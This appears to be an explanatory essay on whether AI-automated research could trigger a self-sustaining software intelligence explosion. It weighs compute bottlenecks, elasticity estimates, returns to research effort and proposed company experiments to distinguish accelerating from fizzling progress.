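No real quantity can become infinite, so E would have to fall before the five years were up. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Jones's equation doesn't include this limit because he wrote it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year.

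AI will also help with some parts of the work more than others. By Amdahl's law, the parts it can't improve would then limit the total gain, and the acceleration would be only a temporary "growth spurt", as Cunningham and colleagues call it. Some parts are already close to a natural limit. Code that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, for example, can get at most twice as fast.

An acceleration might also be narrow. The loop needs only the capabilities that help find better algorithms, so AI could improve rapidly at speeding up programs, where a test gives a quick and clear score, and slowly at running a hospital. Broad capabilities would accelerate only if algorithmic gains kept carrying over to them, and a shortage of suitable data could prevent that. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but add that a narrow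 system might find something of general use, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

### How strong the loop is now

To estimate the loop's strength, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three factors:

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The calculation assumes that both triple every year, so the return is 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Across past models, tripling training compute added about 7 points to the index, and the calculation assumes that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

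The remaining condition is that each index point of capability raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. At roughly that rate, a 7-point gain triples research productivity, which is just enough to find the next tripling of efficiency in the same time as the last one. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

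Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain in engineers' productivity at about 9 per cent a point since the launch of coding agents. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

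That estimate takes its fourfold gain from the staff poll, which probably overstated it. A twofold gain would give 4 per cent a point. The poll also asked about a different model, Mythos Preview, and about people's own output, which is only one input to research. But the recent figure could be higher than the average over all 16 points. If the first 8 points had added nothing and the last 8 had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

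The 15 per cent threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and each implies a different threshold if everything else stays the same:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pre-training of small models) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pre-training of the largest models) | 18% |
| 3-fold (the figure they use) | 15% |
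| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 7% |

If the highest estimate of progress is right, the loop would already be strong enough at 9 per cent. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The same quantity can also be estimated from spending. Studies imply that one more index point is worth as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of an AI researcher. If companies spend efficiently, the research gained per point is roughly that benefit multiplied by the share of the research budget that goes to running AI. To meet the 15 per cent threshold, this share would have to exceed about half with the higher figure, and no share would be large enough with the lower one. No company has published its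 share, and the studies date from 2023 or earlier, so this too is only a rough check.

### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

AI could supply any number of ideas, but researchers still need chips to test them. If the number of chips is fixed, whether improvements compound depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which companies increase computing power per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power.

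If σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips, is above 1, the two are substitutes, and adding AI researchers can keep speeding up progress on the same chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of chips eventually limits progress however many researchers there are. Acceleration would then require the direct elasticity alone to exceed 1. That is implausible, because it would mean that even a fixed team of people with no help from AI would make progress faster and faster.

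Whitfill and Wu compared wages, chip prices, staff numbers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Measured this way, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and staff is 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes.

They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages as the largest models grew. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would make researchers and experiments almost perfect complements. More efficient algorithms don't remove this bottleneck, because they improve the efficiency of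 the experiments and the largest models by the same proportion.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so one of the second version's two inputs is a guess. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three.

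Even if the inputs are complements, software progress could speed up a lot before chips became the limit. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold.

Companies can also use the money they earn from better AI to buy more chips, so progress could accelerate without being self-sustaining in the sense used here. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

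### Estimates of the returns to software research

Suppose that AI does all the research, chips are not a limit, and doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the effective number of AI researchers. The total elasticity is then 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 if λ is greater than β. Economists write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research effort, or the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort.

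Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers have made it steadily more efficient since 2013. Later work looks at AI itself. It includes Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects the estimates and adds a new one:

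| Source | Based on | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden) | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
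| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that progress would keep accelerating after an initial speed-up.

The data are also weaker than the table suggests. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting papers in each field, but ideas cross between fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which draw heavily on work in computer vision. Erdil and colleagues found that assuming research effort makes no difference may predict progress at least as well as any available measure of it. If so, the data can't show whether more researchers speed up progress, let alone by how much.

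Accounting for computing power lowers the estimates a lot. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power makes up about two-thirds of research spending at AI companies. If so, in a standard model where neither researchers nor computing power is a strict bottleneck, adding AI researchers without adding chips yields only a third of the full return. This reduces the language-model estimate from 1.89 to 0.63 and brings all their other estimates below 1 as well.

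### Gains that depend on scale

Past progress may also be a poor guide to progress on fixed chips. An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by removing improvements from small models and measuring how much more computing power the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 10. They judged from published estimates that other innovations had added less than another factor of 10 at that scale.

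Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older network design, was about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a better level that took more training. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2017 put the advantage at about 77-fold. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Their own models had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models rely on extrapolation.

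The doubt is about whether a company with today's largest computers would make further gains if it stopped buying chips, not whether it would keep its past ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) makes the related argument that the algorithmic advances that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate.

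A good reply is that researchers found algorithms suited to increasing computing power because their computing power was increasing. If chips were scarce, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well without additional computing power, and so would an AI system told to improve itself on fixed hardware, though nobody knows how many such methods there are.

### More tasks and more copies

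In the models so far, enough weak researchers can do the work of one strong researcher. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

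Improvements compound only if the range of tasks AI can do and its efficiency both grow fast enough. If AI gets faster only at tasks it can already do, progress is limited by how fast people can do the rest. If it learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing power has to cover more work.

The efficiency figure in the table is the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold), divided by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 a year (about 2.4-fold). The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes successfully half the time, which doubled every 131 days after 2023. If long tasks are as common in research as in METR's test set, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people.

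Tadepalli then drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times. Both figures were above 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. This share is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges come from sparse historical data and the model leaves out experiments. The simulation is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Acceleration occurred in 85 per cent of the draws with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Existing estimates of efficiency growth range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

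### What different self-modifications would relieve

A company can use a better scaffold in its research immediately, but the total gain is limited because the underlying AI model's weights stay fixed. In these growth models, the improvement therefore appears as a temporary rise in the growth rate.

A company can run more copies of a model on the same chips if each copy needs less computing power. If computing power for experiments has a weight of two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, twice as many AI researchers would do about 1.26 times as much research. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, the extra copies would add nothing directly, but the company could use some of the chips for experiments instead. For example, if running AI took up 20 per cent of its research chips, halving the computing power each copy needs would free enough chips for 12.5 per cent more experiments.

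The copies may also run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite METR experiments in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but found almost none after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People were slower to start but kept making progress, at roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent increase in speed.

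Choosing better experiments directly relieves the computing bottleneck. With the same weights, twice as many useful experiments would produce about 1.59 times as much research. The gain could be much larger if small experiments could replace big ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can trust results from experiments a thousandth of the usual size can run a thousand times as many. That is still a one-time gain, because sustaining acceleration would require each generation of AI to extrapolate from smaller experiments than the last, and the results on scale suggest that small experiments can mislead. AIDE²'s rewritten search strategies were a modest step towards choosing better experiments, but the ignition test was inconclusive about whether they made the agent better at making improvements.

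### Acceleration or fizzling out

Chan, Winter and colleagues make the best case for acceleration in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI's computers alone could do the work of about 20 million such researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Using Ho and Whitfill's average estimates, without the reduction for computing power, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months as at the start.

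The same series reaches infinity about two months later, so its timing can't be literally right. It also uses a λ of 1.40, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Most economists assume that it less than doubles the pace, because researchers get in one another's way. But with λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold pace still arrives after about 23 months, so the argument doesn't depend on a λ above 1.

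Chan and colleagues also give reasons why r might be higher than estimated. Most of the estimates leave out improvements to post-training and scaffolds, and one outstanding researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Whitfill and Cunningham co-wrote the paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a METR note about it with the same title (2026), they write that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

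Progress could fizzle out even if AI is good at research. Companies have always found better algorithms while buying many more chips, and the largest gains came from methods that needed those chips. The estimates of r fall below 1 once they allow for fixed computing power. If near-frontier experiments are essential, a million more researchers will mostly wait for chips. This case seems slightly stronger for a company whose computing power stopped growing, but it relies on a guess about spending shares and on Whitfill and Wu's less certain version.

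Even if the acceleration fizzled out, it could first produce very large gains. If automation suddenly made research ten times as fast and the total elasticity was 0.8, algorithmic efficiency that had been growing at 100 per cent a year would rise 100,000-fold in four and a half years before growth fell back to its old rate, provided there was that much left to discover. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace is therefore consistent with improvements either compounding or fizzling out.

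To tell them apart, a company would need to measure how much more research gets done with a more capable model when the staff and chips stay the same. It could give matched teams equal computing power, randomly assign each team the old or new model, and count only algorithmic gains that hold up in large training runs. Repeating this with every new model would show whether the gain per index point was approaching the threshold or shrinking as the easy discoveries ran out. Varying the computing power as well would show whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list trials like these among the data they would like from AI companies. Because the trials would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.
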